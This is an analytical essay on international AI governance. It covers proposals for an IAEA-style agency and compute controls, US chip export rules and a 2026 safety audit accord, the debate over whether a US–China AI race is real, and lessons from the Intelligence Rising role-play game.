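Critics of an "IAEA for AI" objected that governments do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about the nuclear danger when they founded the agency in 1957. Belfield replied that the main governments already saw advanced AI as a possible threat to national security, and that tests by safety institutes would provide evidence of how serious the threat was. His reply is reasonable but incomplete, because governments can read the same evidence and still want different things.

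Another objection is that uranium is a physical material and AI is software. Belfield answered that only the finished model is intangible, and that training it takes an enormous building full of rare equipment, which inspectors can find and monitor much as they monitor a uranium enrichment plant. He also pointed out that chip production is more concentrated than nuclear manufacturing. Many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three companies, while each item on the main international list of controlled nuclear goods has six to 59 manufacturers.

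This works well for training, but it does not help once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Sastry and colleagues, including Belfield, had conceded that anyone with moderate expertise could then skip the expensive training stage. Nuclear history has no close parallel, since a state with a weapon design still needs uranium or plutonium. Sastry and colleagues also noted that chips are harder to detect at borders than nuclear material because they are not radioactive.

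Belfield disagreed with critics who called the IAEA a failure, citing assessments that it had been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring compliance. It has 178 member states, but it took thirteen years to produce its model agreement on inspections. Belfield presented this as a reason for patience, but it is also a reason for worry, since he thought training runs might grow 10,000-fold in about half that time.

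Belfield said the plan would be much less effective if extra compute stopped producing better models, if companies struggled to concentrate enough electricity in one place, if algorithms became much more efficient, or if developers learned to spread training across many distant sites. Algorithms were already improving steadily when he wrote, and it was unclear whether spending at the frontier would keep growing faster than they improved.

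### Events since 2024

Belfield had expected the first rules to create pressure for stronger ones, but President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order in January 2025, before Belfield posted the paper. The revocation ended the federal duty to report large training runs. AGORA, a database of AI policies, marks the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Thresholds survived elsewhere, and California put the figure of 10²⁶ into a law on frontier developers later that year.

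The closest equivalent to his chip agreement, a US rule of January 2025, did not last either. The rule offered advanced chips and models to countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The Commerce Department began to withdraw it that May, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

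The US government kept its controls aimed at China but changed their terms in January 2026, when it set conditions for licensing sales of some advanced chips there. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) caps shipments of each product at half the volume sold for use in the United States and requires buyers to screen remote users. It allows some sales, whereas Belfield had described a total ban when he argued that his agreement would at least offer China a way back to the market.

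Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them, a gap that Sastry and colleagues had identified in 2024. Existing rules depended on who owned the buyer. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* describes May 2026 guidance confirming that a company headquartered in China needs a licence even for chips it uses elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 went further by requiring licences for advanced chips in any data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, whoever owns it.

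The November rule supports the view that governments can restrict access to compute as well as chip sales, though it is too recent to show how well enforcement works. It gives less support to Belfield's wider plan, in which countries would earn access by regulating AI safely. Under the rule, access depends on the customer's nationality, so a Chinese developer cannot qualify by submitting its models to better tests.

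Auditing has made more visible progress. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027.

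The accord adopts the first mechanism on the 2020 list, but it does not yet meet the conditions that Avin and colleagues set a year later. Each company hires its own auditor, who may check the company against standards it wrote itself. Stan found no deadline for the auditors to finish, and because the pledge is voluntary, the government has no obvious way to penalise a company that fails. That could change, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. Nvidia, the main chip designer, has also signed, but the published deadlines do not make its sales depend on whether its customers pass their audits.

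## Arguments about an AI race between the United States and China

Belfield's proposed project would bring the United States and its allies together and leave China out. Ó hÉigeartaigh has worked more on how to stop the two countries from treating AI as a contest that one of them must win. He began this work with Stephen Cave in 2017, the year China announced its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

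Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the dangers of talking about a race from those of running one and of winning it. Even if nobody is racing, such talk can do harm by making people in other countries look like threats and leaving less room to discuss how to make AI safe and share its benefits. It can also start a race, because a government that thinks its rival is racing has a reason to race too. In an actual race, developers gain by cutting corners on safety, and armed conflict becomes more likely. Winning is also dangerous because, even if the winner's AI worked as intended, one government or company might hold enormous power over everyone else.

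As alternatives, they suggested presenting AI as a shared project for the global good and cooperating on uses where safety matters most. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) listed two more ideas for study in *AGI*, slides for a talk on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks). These were a joint project to develop AGI and a global agreement to share its benefits, but he did not work out how either would operate.

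In their 2018 paper, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that talk of a race partly reflected real events, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and governments were setting ambitious goals. They did not settle how much of the race was real. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) agrees with them that even the narrative of a race makes safety precautions less likely, but says that in practice a race had "long since established itself".

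### The race as a fiction

In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh took a firmer position. He argued that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still was one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he found the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West. Many of the people telling the story stood to gain from investment or looser regulation. In his view, the existing race to AGI was mostly between American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces the paper's central passage.

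He denied only that China's government had joined a race for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in AI large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. The two countries do compete over chips, markets, military uses of AI and talented people, and his 2019 slides described many such competitions, each with its own changing leader. Evidence of a state-led Chinese project to build AGI would count heavily against his claim, but evidence that Chinese companies make good models and want to sell them would not.

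He followed this with a preprint, *When the Chips Are Down*, dated 28 April 2026, on how technology companies and investors used the race story to gain influence. His co-authors were Coleman Snell, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu and Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI publication Transformer. Liu set out much of the research in a companion article in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

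Liu traced the lobbying back to 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice to the Trump administration on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every request, including looser copyright rules for training data.

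People who agreed that the United States needed to win against China also supported opposite policies. At a summit in September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity to spread American technology abroad. Each position suited the speaker's company. The goal of winning had support from both parties in Congress. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell endorsing it at the same hearing.

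Lobbying explains why the story of a race spread so well in Washington, but it cannot show that the story is false, because a company can profit from a true claim. The case for calling the race a fiction therefore rests mainly on what China has said and done. Liu acknowledged that some of the story's advocates were sincere. She also disclosed that Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, had paid for work at two of the research organisations that appear to have shaped President Biden's China policy.

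Here Liu had several kinds of evidence:

- **Plans.** The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It is about spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI.
- **Language.** China's main economic planning body compares AI to electricity and the steam engine, technologies that many countries can use at once. The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence".
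- **Resources.** The government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state project on the American model would need. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, even if the Chinese state has not adopted that goal. Published plans could also leave out a secret programme. More importantly, China's restraint may be partly forced. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Their strategy might change if those limits eased. The documents are good evidence that Beijing was not racing to build AGI in early 2026, but weaker evidence of what it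 would do with more chips.

### The case for racing, and a position in between

Supporters of a race are mainly concerned with the future. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government and was led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the case more starkly in 2024, writing in the section of *Situational Awareness* titled "The Free World Must Prevail" that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI eventually, and thought a comfortable American lead would leave time for safety work.

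If Aschenbrenner is right about the stakes, the AI+ Initiative's omission of AGI hardly matters, because China would join the race once its leaders understood them. His argument also assumes that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a lasting advantage, and that racing is the best way to prevent a rival from getting it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) disputed both assumptions in *Against racing to AGI*. They thought it unclear whether the winner would dominate the losers, and argued that racing would make nuclear crises more dangerous and safety research less likely to succeed. They added that fear of a rival's dominance is as much a reason to seek an agreement as to race. Their conclusion depends on cooperation being achievable, which Aschenbrenner and those who share his view doubt.

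The same two philosophers later joined the political scientist Matthew Rendall in taking a position between Ó hÉigeartaigh's and Aschenbrenner's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" but could feel compelled to start racing because of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, leaving both worse off. AI makes the dilemma harder to manage because AI capabilities cannot be counted the way missiles can. Each side may misjudge the other's strength, and a government that fears losing its nuclear deterrent may strike early in a crisis, even if the fear is unfounded.

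Rendall and colleagues identified three dangers for the United States: it could lose the race, the race could cause a war, or either side could build AI that nobody controls. They recommended more work on safety, both alone and with China, and less provocation. Ó hÉigeartaigh's view is closer to theirs than the word "fiction" suggests, since he has also warned that talk of a race could help create one. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson argued more simply that the contest with China is not a race and would not be worth running if it were.

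### The evidence from late 2026

Chinese companies have been trying to keep up with American ones. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing products. An unnamed US official told Reuters, for its November report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

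The accusations are evidence that Chinese companies care about the frontier, but they are weaker evidence of the government's aims. Distillation lets a company follow a leader cheaply but does little to help it overtake one, so it fits a strategy of catching up and spreading AI through industry at least as well as it fits a sprint to superintelligence. It also complicates Aschenbrenner's case, because a lead that rivals can copy provides little margin for safety. He would probably reply that American companies should guard their models better, and his essay series called for much tighter security.

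Diplomacy has moved further than the race story suggests. When Liu wrote in spring 2026, the two governments were only considering official talks on AI. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for AI to remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements released afterwards.

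These talks show that the rivalry does not rule out cooperation, as Ó hÉigeartaigh has long maintained, but not that Washington has stopped seeing AI as a race. Two months before the Shenzhen meeting, Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the United States tightened its controls on Chinese companies' use of chips in the same month as the meeting. Rivals can also negotiate during an arms race, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

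### Intelligence Rising

Avin has approached the same problem through Intelligence Rising, a role-play game in which players act as governments and companies developing advanced AI. He tested a first version in 2017 with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and developed it with Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox. A grant to Avin from the Centre for Effective Altruism's Long Term Future Fund supported the early work, according to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019).

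A session usually has eight to twelve players in four teams: the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years and runs roughly as follows:

1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can invent freely, and decides which AI research to pursue. It may keep these choices secret.
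3. The facilitator works out the results of all the teams' choices together. They depend on each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power, and sometimes on dice.
4. The facilitator describes how the world has changed, including any new AI systems and the harms they cause. Every second turn brings an American presidential election.

Research moves the teams up a "technology tree" towards radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that reaches the top can deploy its system, and a dice roll, weighted by earlier safety work, typically determines whether the system is safe.

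*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Companies nearly always began racing one another when research was public. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, then often neglected it until the end. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the deploying team the option to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Chinese players tended to merge into a single bloc, while American companies more often deceived their own government. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events.

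The games often ended violently. In quite a few, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI. In about a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed AI development without stopping it. Agreements to slow down or build AI jointly were rare, and at least one party usually cheated. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years and agreed on ways to check compliance, or when they paused before reaching the most advanced systems. The facilitators also came to think that governments would need guarantees of one another's independence, since a country that expects to lose its way of life has little reason to let a rival finish developing its AI.

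These are plausible stories about how a race could go wrong, but they are weak evidence about how states behave. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox designed the game, ran the sessions and interpreted them, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and wrote rules under which companies would get ahead of governments that stayed passive. Most players came from Europe and North America, and many worked on AI or were training to. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that "China" took safety at least as seriously as the United States, they are describing how these players imagined Chinese leaders.

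The game also cannot settle the dispute over Ó hÉigeartaigh's thesis, because it gives the Chinese team a technology tree leading to transformative AI, and he questions whether Beijing is pursuing that technology at all. It is more useful for showing players how a bad outcome can follow from choices that each seemed sensible at the time. The facilitators reported that it made players more aware of cybersecurity and humbler about their own plans, though these were impressions from conversations during and just after games.

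### Working with Chinese researchers

Ó hÉigeartaigh has also tried to build the cooperation he recommends. In 2020 he published *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* with Whittlestone, Yang Liu of Cambridge and two researchers in Beijing, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhe Liu of Peking University. They argued that mistrust between the West and East Asia comes more from misunderstanding, and less from fundamental disagreement, than people often suppose. In their view, countries can also agree on practical rules while holding different values, and can cooperate on some uses of AI without agreeing on the others. They recommended translating important documents, exchanging researchers and planning research together.

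That approach is more promising for safety standards than for conflicts of interest such as the status of Taiwan, which better translation will not resolve. But there is some evidence that rhetoric obstructs cooperation. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained about the opening line of America's AI Action Plan, in which the United States declares a race for global dominance. The participant said the line had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

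Ó hÉigeartaigh opposes the race because he takes the danger from AI seriously. His sense of its urgency seems to have grown. In the 2019 slides he called AGI a "speculative future prospect" that might one day seem imminent. In a line that Liu quoted in 2026, he wrote that "the world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction", treating catastrophe as a possible result of policies that governments are already choosing. He gives no probability in either remark, and "lost" could equally mean the collapse of civilisation or human extinction.
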